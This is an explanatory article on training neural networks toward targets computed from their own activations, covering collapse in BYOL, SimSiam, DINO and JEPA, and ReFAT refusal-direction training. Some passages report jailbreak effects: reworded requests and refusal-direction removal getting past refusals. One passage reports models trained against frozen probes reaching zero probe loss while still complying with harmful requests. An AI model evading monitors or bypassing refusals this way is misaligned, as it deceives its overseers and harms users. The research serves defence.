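# Training a model toward targets computed from its own changing activations

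## What does it mean for a model to supply its own training target?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce a loss. The loss measures how far the network's output is from a target. The target usually comes from outside the network, such as a person's label for a photograph or the next word of a book. Some methods replace all or part of that outside target with a quantity computed from the network being trained. This quantity may be the network's internal state, the score of a small classifier attached to that state, or the network's own predictions when it has extra information.

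The idea has long been used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and it later became a common way to train image models without labels. Its use in language models is recent and growing fast. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) puts the number of papers descended from just one such method at more than two hundred by August 2026.

A target computed from the network changes as training updates the weights, whereas a label stays fixed. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) mentions this only briefly, as a property of training without labels in general. Most of what can go wrong with these methods results from the changing targets.

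### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, and most of the work on language models uses activations taken from that total. An activation depends on both the input and the model's weights, so the same prompt produces a different activation after the weights are updated.

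Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space. For example, moving along one direction corresponds to a prompt being more harmful. Researchers usually find such a direction by taking the difference in means. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) averaged the last-token activations for 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions separately, then subtracted one average from the other.

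Four activations of two numbers each are enough to show the arithmetic (real activations have thousands). Suppose two harmful prompts produce (4, 5) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones produce (1, 2) and (3, 0). The harmful mean is (5, 5) and the harmless mean is (2, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). How far an activation lies along this direction is found by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. For (4, 5), that gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The other harmful prompt gives 7.6, and the harmless ones give 2.2 and 1.8.

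A direction computed this way depends on the prompts used. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate refusal direction for each set of prompts it studies and argues that a single direction does not fully capture refusal.

Adding a cut-off turns the direction into a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from activations. A cut-off of 4.5, midway between the two group averages of 7 and 2, classifies all four prompts correctly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) writes the score of a linear probe as z = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights and b is an offset. A positive score indicates the unwanted property. In the toy case, w is (0.6, 0.8) and b is −4.5. Developers more often fit w and b to labelled examples than compute them from group means, but the probe has the same form either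 way.

The standard measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The toy probe ranks all four harmful–harmless pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. This means that a straight cut separates the two conditions perfectly at that layer, as *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) says of its own probes.

### Teacher, student and stop-gradient

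When one network is trained to match another's output, the network that supplies the target is the teacher and the one being updated is the student. In self-distillation, both are versions of the same model. The teacher may be an earlier copy, or the current model with extra information in its prompt, such as the solution to a problem the student must solve without it.

Developers can freeze the teacher at the start or update it as the student changes. One way to update it is a hard refresh, which copies the student's weights into the teacher now and then and keeps the teacher frozen in between. Another is a running average, in which the new teacher weights at every step are τ times the old teacher weights plus (1 − τ) times the student's. With τ at 0.99, the student's weights contribute only 1% of the average at each step, so the teacher lags behind the student.

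For language models, the target is often a probability distribution over the next token, and the usual measure of mismatch is the KL divergence. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the teacher's probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5 each, the sum is about 0.37. It is zero only when the distributions agree. Swapping the teacher and student gives about 0.51. Robert and Qader explain that the order used here pushes the student to cover every option to which the teacher gives substantial probability, while the reverse order pushes it to settle on one. Developers also use KL divergence to penalize a model for moving away from the original model, which in that case is a fixed reference.

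To reduce a loss, training software computes its gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. A label doesn't depend on the weights, but a target computed by the same network does, so an update can reduce the loss by moving the target toward the output. A stop-gradient excludes this dependence from the gradient by treating the target as a constant during the update. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) defines it this way for the image method SimSiam. The target can still change between steps because the software recomputes it from the new weights.

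### Sorting the methods

These methods differ in what the developer reads from the model, when the developer refreshes the source of the target, and what enters from outside the loop. Anything held fixed outside the loop is an anchor.

| Method | Read from the model | Refreshed | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster | Activations, grouped into clusters | At intervals | The images |
| BYOL | Activations | By moving average | The images and a chosen list of distortions |
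| SimSiam | Activations | Every step | The images and a chosen list of distortions |
| ReFAT | Direction | Every 4 steps | Prompts sorted by harm, written refusals |
| Frozen probes | Probe score | Never | Labelled completions, the original model |
| Continuously updated probes | Probe score | Every step | Labelled completions, the original model |
| OPSD | Output distribution | Never | Reference solutions |
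| CGTR | Output distribution | When reward has risen | The reward |
| SDPO | Output distribution | By moving average | Feedback such as error messages from running code |

ReFAT, the training method of Yu and colleagues, does not quite fit the idea of a model supplying its own training target, because its loss compares the model's answer with a written refusal. The developer removes a direction from the model's activations while it answers. ReFAT still belongs here because that direction comes from the model and the developer recomputes it as the model changes.

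"Never" in the table applies to the instrument, not its reading. A frozen probe keeps its w and b, but it scores the current model's activations, which change at every step. Similarly, a frozen teacher evaluates whatever text the student currently writes.

In ordinary training on model-written text, the model or an earlier one writes the training data, so the target is a finished string of words that stays the same however the network changes afterwards. This practice has a well-known failure, usually called model collapse, in which rare kinds of text vanish over successive generations of models until the output narrows toward a single type. Robert and Qader attribute it to finite sampling, in which each generation learns from a limited sample of the last one's output and rare cases drop out of the sample. They think model collapse describes well what self-distillation failures look like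 but doesn't explain their cause well. Some self-distillation methods also have the student write text first, but the target is then the teacher's probabilities at each position in that text.

### A loop with one number in it

A network with a single weight, θ, illustrates how a moving target behaves. The network's output is θ, and its target is cθ, with a stop-gradient on the target. The loss is half the squared difference between output and target, so its gradient is θ − cθ. With a step size of 0.5, each update subtracts half of this gradient from θ.

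If θ starts at 1 and c = 0.8, the target is 0.8 and the update moves θ halfway there, to 0.9. The target then becomes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it has moved further in the same direction. Each step reduces θ by 10%, leaving it at 0.12 after 20 steps. If c = 1.2 instead, the first target is 1.2 and the update brings θ closer to it, to 1.1. But the target then becomes 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.22. Each step increases θ by 10%, and it reaches 6.7 after 20 steps.

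If the target also includes an outside value a, so that it becomes 0.8θ + 0.2a, each update removes 10% of the distance between θ and a. As a result, θ settles at a from any starting point, even though a has a weight of only one fifth in the target.

| Target | θ after 20 steps | Loss at the start | Loss after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8θ | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 1.2θ | 6.7 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
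| 0.8θ + 0.2a, with a = 2 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

Refreshing the target less often slows the process but doesn't change where θ is heading. If the developer recomputes the target only every fourth step, θ falls to 0.35 after 20 steps with c = 0.8 and grows to 2.4 with c = 1.2. θ settles only if the target never changes, at 0.8 when c = 0.8 and at 1.2 when c = 1.2.

Without the stop-gradient, the gradient is (1 − c)² × θ, which is 0.04θ for both values of c. Each step then shrinks θ by 2%, because shrinking θ also shrinks the gap between it and its target. With the stop-gradient, θ grows without limit when c = 1.2, and when c = 0.8 it shrinks five times faster than it would without one. The stop-gradient therefore doesn't prevent a collapse to zero in this example. Chen and He found that it was essential for preventing one in their image network, so that larger network must have some relevant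 feature that this example lacks.

Reinforcement learning has a published counterpart to the toy. In temporal-difference learning, a program estimates the future reward it can expect from each state. The target for one state is the reward just received plus the program's own estimate for the next state, reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this bootstrapping, because the estimates define their own targets. The alternative is to wait and add up the rewards that actually arrive. *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as an optimisation in which the function to minimise changes at every iteration, and works through a classic case of failure. The case has two states and no rewards, and a single weight θ sets the estimates at θ for the first state and 2θ for the second. If training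 updates only the first state, its target is 2γθ, which is the toy loop with c = 2γ. A discount factor of 0.4 gives c = 0.8 and one of 0.6 gives c = 1.2, and θ grows without limit when γ is above one half.

Two details of their case apply to other loops. First, the process converges even at γ = 0.6 when training covers both states equally, so c depends on which inputs the developer trains on as well as on the rule for the target. Second, whether θ should shrink depends on what it represents. In this temporal-difference example, shrinking toward zero is the right result because there are no rewards and the correct estimate is zero. If θ were the distance between the harmful and harmless groups of activations, the same shrinkage would be a serious failure, because the groups would lose their separation.

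### Drift, rotation, collapse and loss of validity

Drift is any change over training in the target computed for the same inputs. Drift alone does not indicate a problem. All three runs in the table drift, and in the anchored run the target rises from 1.2 toward 2, which a developer would want if 2 is the right value.

Collapse is the loss of the distinctions that a target depends on. If θ measures the gap between harmful and harmless activations, the run with c = 0.8 is collapsing, because seven eighths of the gap is gone by step 20 and in the limit no probe could detect it.

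Rotation takes at least two numbers, so it needs the four activations from earlier. Suppose that training turns all of them by 90 degrees.

| Prompt | Activation before | Score on old direction | Activation after | Score on old direction | Score on recomputed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 5) | 6.4 | (−5, 4) | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Harmful | (6, 5) | 7.6 | (−5, 6) | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−2, 1) | −0.4 | 2.2 |
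| Harmless | (3, 0) | 1.8 | (0, 3) | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The AUROC along the old direction falls from 1 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Recomputing the difference in means gives (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the old direction, and the AUROC along this new direction is 1. The network still separates the two classes perfectly, but anyone still using the old direction would conclude that it no longer does.

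Real networks can show a mixture of the two. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studied image classifiers that learned one task after another and tested whether probes could still recover the classes of the earliest task. A linear translation of the later activations restored most of the probes' accuracy, so much of the information had only moved. The remaining loss in accuracy looks like real degradation.

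Loss of validity is the hardest of these to detect from inside the loop. A target is valid while it still correctly sorts new cases whose labels come from outside the loop. In the anchored run, θ moves from 1 toward 2. If the correct value is 2, the target is steadily improving. If the correct value is 1, training moves a correct weight to a wrong value, even though nothing collapses and the end point is stable. The run produces the same numbers in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the loop.

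The loss can't be used to tell these outcomes apart. In the table of runs, the collapsing run and the anchored run have exactly the same loss at every step, because the gap in each shrinks by 10% per step. The same problem arises with probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a loss that is zero for any activation whose probe score is −1 or lower. In the toy example, the four prompts have an average loss of 1.75 before training. After the rotation, the old probe scores all four below −2, so the loss is zero even though the harmful and harmless activations are as far apart as before. The loss would also be zero if all four activations had collapsed to the point (1, 1), or if the model had really stopped producing harmful answers. In that paper's experiments, language models were trained against frozen probes, and the probe loss went to zero but the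 models kept complying with harmful requests.

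## Why does a network trained to predict itself not output a constant?

Suppose a developer makes two distorted versions of a photograph, called views, for instance by cropping one and changing the colours of the other, and trains a network to give both the same activation. The network could do this by encoding only what the views share, such as a dog. It could also give every image the same vector. The loss would then be zero, its lowest possible value, but the activations would carry no information about the images.

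Contrastive methods prevent a constant output with a loss that also pushes apart the activations of different images, usually by comparing each image with many others. In 2020 two methods, BYOL and SimSiam, dropped this comparison and still learned useful activations, even though a constant output would have minimized their loss. Much of the theory of self-supplied targets comes from attempts to explain how they avoid it.

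### BYOL and SimSiam

Both methods have been superseded as image models, but later systems reuse their parts. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) report the odd result that led to BYOL in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. They froze a network with random weights and trained a second network to predict its outputs. They then fitted a linear probe to each network's activations and measured how often it picked the right one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The probe scored 1.4% on the random network and 18.8% on the trained one. A network improved by predicting poor targets in this way can then supply better targets for further training.

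BYOL turns this into a continuous process. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The software makes two views of each image.
2. The student computes a vector for one view, and a small extra network called the predictor turns that vector into a guess at the teacher's output.
3. The teacher, which has no predictor, computes its output for the other view.
4. The software scales both vectors to length 1 and takes the squared distance between them as the loss, with a stop-gradient on the teacher's side. It adds the same loss with the views swapped.
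5. It updates the student and the predictor to reduce the loss, then moves the teacher's weights slightly toward the student's by a running average.

A standard-sized network trained this way scored 74.3%, compared with 76.5% for one baseline trained with labels and 0.1% for guessing. Grill and colleagues also did shorter training runs, changing one part at a time.

| Version of BYOL | ImageNet accuracy |
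|---|---|
| Moving-average teacher and predictor | 72.5% |
| Teacher never updated | 18.8% |
| Student's current weights used as teacher | 0.3% |
| No predictor | 0.2% |
| Student's current weights used as teacher, faster-learning predictor | 66.5% |

A slow teacher is not essential, although the third row suggests that it is. The last row contradicts the third, and SimSiam settled the question by working without a separate teacher. It uses the same weights to process both views, with the predictor on one side and a stop-gradient on the other. Chen and He reached 67.7% accuracy with it after a short training run. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 0.1% and the loss dropped to its minimum almost immediately.

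Chance-level accuracy doesn't prove collapse, since a network whose training diverges can score the same. So Chen and He also measured the spread of the outputs. They scaled each output vector to length 1 and took the standard deviation of each coordinate across images. The squared coordinates of such a vector add up to 1, so if the vectors point evenly in all directions, each of the d coordinates has an average square of 1/d and a standard deviation of 1/√d. SimSiam's outputs have 2,048 coordinates, so evenly spread outputs would give a standard deviation of about 0.022. The measured standard deviation stayed near that value with the stop-gradient and was zero without it.

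The test distinguishes collapse from other failures. When Chen and He froze the predictor at random values, accuracy was only 1.5%, but the loss stayed high. This means the network had failed to learn its task rather than collapsed, since a collapsed network predicts its targets perfectly and would have a low loss.

### The derivation with two weights

The one-weight loop with c = 0.8 shrank to zero with or without a stop-gradient. It had no trained predictor, and adding one changes the result.

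Let each image be a single number with mean 0 and variance 1. Each view adds its own independent noise of variance v, so each view has variance 1 + v and the two views have covariance 1. The encoder multiplies a view by w and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The network must therefore match p·w·x₁ to w·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the views. Averaged over images, half the squared error is

½w² × [p²(1 + v) − 2p + (1 + v)].

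Without a stop-gradient, the gradient on w is w times the bracket. The bracket is smallest at p = 1/(1 + v), where it equals (1 + v) − 1/(1 + v), which is positive whenever v > 0. With v = 0.25, it never falls below 0.45. So w shrinks to zero whatever the predictor does. The noise in the second view is unpredictable, so the only way to reduce the error it causes is to make every output smaller.

With a stop-gradient on w·x₂, the two gradients become

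- on w: p·w·(p(1 + v) − 1)
- on p: w²·(p(1 + v) − 1)

For any value of w, both are zero when p = 1/(1 + v), which is 0.8 in the example. The prediction is then the best available linear estimate of the target. Some error remains, but changing w on the prediction side can't reduce it, and the stop-gradient prevents training from reducing it through the target. The encoder can therefore stay at a non-zero value.

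The stop-gradient alone doesn't prevent collapse. Without a predictor (p fixed at 1), the gradient on w is v·w, and w still shrinks to zero. Removing the stop-gradient would make the gradient 2v·w, so here the stop-gradient only halves the speed at which w shrinks. Chen and He give the same explanation for SimSiam's 0.1% accuracy without a predictor.

Even with both parts, the result depends on the starting weights. The weight w grows when p is between 0 and 0.8 and shrinks when p is above 0.8. If the steps are small and both weights learn at the same speed, w² − p² stays constant, so we can work out where a run ends from where it starts.

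| Starting w | Starting p | Speed of predictor | Final w | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Same as encoder | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Same as encoder | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 times faster | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In the second run, w reaches zero before p falls to 0.8. With a faster predictor, p reaches 0.8 first, which fits the last row of the BYOL table. But a predictor 100 times faster would leave w at 0.51 in the first run. The predictor would adapt instead of the encoder, which is the only part the developer keeps, and the encoder would hardly learn.

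### Weight decay and the moving average

This derivation is the smallest case of an analysis in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021), where the encoder and predictor are matrices with no nonlinear steps. Under some simplifying assumptions, such as equal noise in every direction and a symmetric predictor, the matrices split into separate directions that each behave like the two-weight network. Tian, Chen and Ganguli prove that the encoder goes to zero if either the stop-gradient or the predictor is missing, though the proof for a missing stop-gradient needs one further technical condition.

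Tian and colleagues also analyze weight decay, a common practice that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay of strength η adds η·w to the encoder's gradient and η·p to the predictor's. The difference w² − p² then shrinks to zero, so the encoder ends up the same size as the predictor, whatever its starting size. This helps because the predictor settles at a smaller value when v is larger, so an encoder that matches it responds less to directions that the distortions scramble. When they trained BYOL on a smaller image collection, accuracy was 74.5% with weight decay and 70.6% without it.

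Too much weight decay causes collapse. With v = 0.25, zero is the only resting point once the weight decay η exceeds 1/(4(1 + v)), or 0.2. At η = 0.1, if w and p start equal, they settle at 0.68 from any start above 0.12 and go to zero from any start below it.

A moving-average teacher lags behind a growing student. If the teacher's weight is k times the student's, the predictor's resting value is k/(1 + v). Early on, the student grows quickly and k is small, so p only has to rise to perhaps 0.4. As growth slows, k approaches 1 and the resting value rises to 0.8. Tian and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum. The lag slows training and also raises the starting value needed to escape collapse, from 0.12 to 0.20 when η = 0.1 and k = 0.75.

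Although this theory describes linear networks, it also passed a practical test on real ones. Tian and colleagues used it to calculate the predictor directly from the statistics of its inputs instead of training it. On ImageNet, BYOL scored 72.4% with this predictor, 72.5% with its usual two-layer predictor, and 69.9% with a trained linear one.

### Training that minimises nothing

Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that, in general, the updates of BYOL and SimSiam are not the gradient of any smooth function, so the methods are not minimising some other quantity in place of the loss. The two-weight network shows why. If its two gradients came from one function, the rate at which the gradient for w changes with p would equal the rate at which the gradient for p changes with w. The first rate is w(2p(1 + v) − 1) and the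 second is 2w(p(1 + v) − 1), so they differ by w.

We can't assume that this training moves downhill toward a minimum, so Ponce and colleagues ask whether its resting points are stable. For linear networks they are, in general. A run that starts close to a non-trivial resting point returns to it, so longer training won't make it collapse. Ponce and colleagues also prove, without the extra assumptions of Tian and colleagues, that plain minimisation of the loss always collapses a linear network.

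Even if a good resting point is stable, training may not reach it. In 10,000 simulations of a small linear network with random settings, 92.8% of runs with a moving-average teacher ended away from zero, as did 82.0% of runs with only a stop-gradient, and the others collapsed. In a larger experiment on video, the weights had not settled after 300,000 steps under either procedure. Accuracy with only a stop-gradient rose and later fell, while accuracy with a moving average levelled off. The proofs about resting points may therefore have little bearing on a real network whose weights never settle.

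Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, suggest why accuracy can rise before it falls. They leave out the network and let the vectors move directly. Each image has a vector, each class label has a trainable vector, and the loss pulls an image toward its label. If every image fits one class, the classes stay apart. But if a fraction r of the images are "frustrated", meaning that they are pulled toward several labels at once, as ambiguous or mislabelled images might be, they draw the labels together. The only resting point is then where all the label vectors coincide.

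The collapse is slow, because its rate is r times the rate at which ordinary images reach their labels. With 5% frustrated images, it takes about 20 times as long as the initial learning. When Yao and colleagues trained a real network on handwritten digits, accuracy likewise rose and then declined while the loss kept falling. Adding a shared linear layer and a stop-gradient creates resting points where the classes remain separate, and in their experiment the distance between labels levelled off above zero. That was a single run of 200 passes through the data, and they warn that rare collapses remain possible, especially in long runs.

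### The dispute over SimSiam

The experiments leave little doubt that SimSiam needs its stop-gradient, but researchers disagree about what the predictor does. Chen and He proposed that SimSiam alternates between finding the best target vector for each image and fitting the network to those targets. In their account, the ideal target is an average over all possible distortions of the image, and the predictor approximates that average.

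Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* that the averaging belongs on the target side, while SimSiam's predictor is on the other side. They removed the predictor and averaged the target over 10 or 25 distortions of each image, and the model collapsed in both cases. A version with predictors on both sides also collapsed, as did one that kept the single predictor but moved the stop-gradient to its input.

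"How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?" splits each output into the average over all images and a remainder. In a collapse, the average dominates the remainder. The paper argues that the predictor adds one component to the gradient that pushes against the average and another that makes the output's coordinates less correlated. It also reports that a predictor that only adds one vector to the output is enough to prevent collapse.

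Grill and colleagues proposed instead that the predictor must stay close to optimal. With an optimal predictor, the loss measures how much of the target remains unknown given the student's output, and the student can't reduce this loss by discarding information. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. BYOL can work without a separate teacher if the predictor learns faster, but when Tian and colleagues inserted an optimal linear predictor at every step, accuracy on the smaller image collection was about 40%, compared with 74–75% for a trained predictor.

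The two-weight network can't be used to choose between these accounts, because it can collapse only by shrinking, whereas SimSiam scales its outputs to length 1, so they collapse by all pointing the same way. The predictor may not be essential. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, take two images at a time, find the two views from different images whose outputs are closest, and move each of those outputs toward the output for the other view of the same image. This tends to separate the images, and training doesn't collapse even without a predictor. The working versions all have some asymmetry between the output that moves and the output that serves as target, but the versions that failed for Zhang and colleagues show that not every asymmetry works. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) still describes the question as an active research topic.

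### Complete and dimensional collapse

In complete collapse, a network outputs the same vector for every input. In dimensional collapse, the outputs still differ, but only along a few directions, so any information the other directions could have encoded is lost.

The linear analysis accounts for both. Each direction has its own w and p, which can settle at nonzero values in some directions and go to zero in others. Tian and colleagues saw this in BYOL itself, where the spread grew along some directions and shrank toward zero along others. Some of this shrinkage may be useful, if the lost directions carried only the effects of the distortions.

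The output-spread test can miss dimensional collapse. Suppose the outputs have four coordinates, and half the images get (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) while the other half get (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Every vector has length 1 and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5, or 1/√4, so the test gives a perfect result even though the network can tell apart only two groups of images. Detecting the collapse requires measuring how many directions the outputs use, for example with effective rank.

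### DINO: centring and sharpening

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which avoids collapse without a predictor. DINO's student and teacher networks each assign an image a probability for each of K categories that have no predefined meaning. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for a different view of the same image. The teacher is a moving average of the student, with a stop-gradient.

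Such a network can collapse by putting every image in the same category or by giving all the categories equal probability for every image. DINO counters each kind of collapse with an adjustment to the teacher's scores.

Centring subtracts a running average of the teacher's scores. Suppose there are two categories and the teacher gives one image scores of (5, 1) and another (5, 3). The first category scores higher for both images. Subtracting the average, (5, 2), leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the second category now scores higher for the second image. But each image's two scores are also closer together, and the first image's probability for the first category is only 0.73. Sharpening divides the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 raises 0.73 to 0.88. DINO's teacher uses much lower temperatures, between 0.04 and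 0.07.

Caron and colleagues removed centring and sharpening in turn. In both cases the KL divergence between teacher and student went to zero, which they read as a sign of constant output. Without centring, the teacher put all its probability in one category, and without sharpening it spread its probability evenly. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) tracked the average output vector during training and found that it grew rapidly without centring, and that accuracy was lower.

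DINO also depends on the teacher lagging behind the student. It scored 0.1% when the teacher used the student's current weights, 66.6% when the teacher copied the student's weights once per pass through the data, and 72.8% when the teacher was a moving average of the student. Adding a predictor made little difference. The parts that prevent collapse in one method can therefore be unnecessary in another, and a developer can't assume that a stop-gradient or a slow teacher will be enough in a new setting.

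### What current systems use

DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, is a direct descendant of DINO. Its largest network has 6.7 billion parameters, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025). DINOv3 keeps the moving-average teacher but, like DINOv2, replaces simple centring with Sinkhorn-Knopp, a procedure that adjusts the teacher's scores until the images in a batch are spread evenly over the categories.

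Another problem is that the network's activations for small image patches, which tasks such as outlining objects depend on, get worse during long training. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni and colleagues (2025) call this a known but unsolved issue and introduce Gram anchoring to address it. A Gram matrix lists how similar each patch's activation is to every other patch's. Training pushes the student's matrix toward that of a teacher from earlier in training, when the patch activations were better. *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems* (2026), which applies the recipe to microscope images, updates this second teacher only after 197,500, 207,500 and 217,500 steps.

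The Gram matrix is a useful target because rotating the activations doesn't change it. When the four activations in the earlier example turned by 90 degrees, the old direction stopped working, but their similarities to one another stayed the same. Gram anchoring therefore limits the loss of distinctions between patches without fixing where in activation space the network puts them.

The other main family is JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), in which a network receives part of an input and predicts the activations for the hidden part. *MJEPA* (2026) describes the video version, V-JEPA. The student processes a video with large blocks removed, a moving-average teacher processes the whole video, and a predictor estimates the teacher's activations for the missing blocks. A stop-gradient keeps gradients from flowing through the target. This setup uses the same components as BYOL for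 a different task, and it has the same weakness. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Mo and Tong that the moving-average teacher in I-JEPA, the image version, doesn't reliably prevent complete collapse.

One remedy is to hold the targets fixed. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) first trains a network to fill in missing pixels, then freezes it and uses it as the teacher. A constant output no longer gives zero loss, because the teacher's targets differ from one video to the next. However, the frozen teacher can't improve along with the student.

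### Penalising collapse directly

Another approach keeps the moving target and adds a penalty for collapse to the loss. VICReg (2021) counters complete collapse by penalising any coordinate whose variance across inputs is too low, and counters dimensional collapse by penalising covariance between coordinates.

The two-weight network shows how this removes the need for a teacher. With p fixed at 1 and no stop-gradient, the loss is v·w², and w would normally go to zero. Adding a penalty equal to the amount by which the output's standard deviation falls short of 1 gives an ordinary function to minimise, whose minimum isn't at zero. With v = 0.25, w settles at 0.89, the point where the penalty vanishes. If the penalty is multiplied by one fifth, w settles at 0.45.

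*LeJEPA* (2025) specifies the whole distribution of the outputs. Its penalty, SIGReg, pushes them toward an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with equal spread in every direction. As *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) explains, SIGReg projects the outputs onto many random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a bell curve. *LeJEPA* includes a proof that this distribution minimises the worst-case error on later tasks. The method uses no teacher or stop-gradient, and it worked on more than 60 network designs with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Ponce and colleagues noted in 2025 that penalties had not yet succeeded for classifying actions in video. *LeVJEPA* (2026) has since extended the LeJEPA recipe to video, with a single encoder and SIGReg as the only protection against constant outputs.

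An isotropic Gaussian may not be the best target distribution. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) finds that SIGReg doesn't produce one in practice, and that the part of the loss that makes views agree works against it. The paper's looser penalty, which constrains the lengths and directions of the outputs separately, matched LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

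These results show that a network can learn from its own activations without a teacher. It is less clear whether a teacher still helps. In an engineering application, *GURU* (2026) reports that runs relying on a moving-average teacher often collapsed, while runs with SIGReg generally didn't. But the best model on the final task was trained with a moving-average teacher. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) keeps the moving-average teacher because its own penalty limits a different part of the system and doesn't keep the encoder's outputs from collapsing.

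A penalty that forces outputs to differ from one another also can't make a target valid, because the outputs could differ in camera noise as easily as in the scene. In the image methods, people choose the distortions using knowledge such as that a dog remains a dog when the colours change, and that choice largely determines which differences the outputs reflect. BYOL's accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when Grill and colleagues removed the colour distortions, and by 13.1 points when they left only random crops. They acknowledge that other kinds of data would need different distortions, and that designing them could take considerable effort.

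Collapse may be harder to prevent with text than with images. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) points out that hidden image regions vary with their surroundings, so a network that ignores the surroundings has a higher prediction error. A gap in a sentence can often be filled in several plausible ways with different meanings. If the encoder gives all of them nearly the same activation, prediction becomes easier and the loss falls, but the differences in meaning are lost. The training objective then favours partial collapse, and neither a stop-gradient nor a moving-average teacher directly requires the activations to stay distinct.

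## What happens when a direction is recomputed during fine-tuning?

The image methods use a network's whole output vector as the target. Developers who fine-tune language models often use a single direction in the activations instead, such as the refusal direction, which separates the harmful prompts a model refuses from the harmless ones it answers. They can compute the direction once and keep it, or recompute it during fine-tuning, as Yu and colleagues do in ReFAT.

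### How ReFAT trains a model

Yu and colleagues found that when a reworded harmful request gets past a model's refusal training, its activation usually has a smaller component along the refusal direction and so resembles that of a harmless request. ReFAT trains the model to refuse without this component:

1. Every fourth step, the software runs 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts through the current model and takes the difference in means at each layer.
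2. With probability one half, it removes this direction from the activations of the harmful prompts in the batch, in about the last three quarters of the layers.
3. It updates the model to make written refusals more likely after harmful prompts and helpful answers more likely after harmless ones.

The loss is

−½ E[log p(refusal | harmful prompt, direction removed)] − ½ E[log p(refusal | harmful prompt)] − E[log p(helpful answer | harmless prompt)],

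where E is the average over training examples. The first term can fall only if the model learns to refuse without using the direction. The last term keeps it from refusing everything.

In the earlier example, the harmful activation (4, 5) scored 6.4 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing the direction subtracts 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.16, −0.12), with a score of zero. The later layers must then detect that the request is harmful from what remains. After training, the developer no longer changes the activations.

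Yu and colleagues say they recompute the direction because the weights and the activation space change constantly during fine-tuning. Recomputing takes little extra compute. Running 64 extra prompts every four steps adds an average of 16 per step, or half a batch of 32, which agrees with their figure of 1.5 forward passes per step. The extra prompts need no gradients, so each direction acts as a constant in the updates that use it.

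The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered. The prompt-based figures are averages over four kinds of test.

| Model | Test | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt-based | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Direction removed | 53% | 51% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | Prompt-based | 71% | 42% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Direction removed | 86% | 70% | 21% |
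| Gemma-7B | Prompt-based | 35% | 26% | 9% |
| Gemma-7B | Direction removed | 93% | 44% | 19% |

Ordinary refusal training used the same data without removing the direction, so the difference between the last two columns comes from removing it. That difference doesn't show that recomputing the direction helped, because no run used a direction frozen at the start. The appendices describe a search over how often and in which layers to remove the direction, but not over how often to recompute it. Training Llama-3-8B also took only roughly 300 steps, or one pass through about 10,000 examples, which may not be long enough for a frozen direction to become badly outdated.

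### Comparisons with a frozen direction

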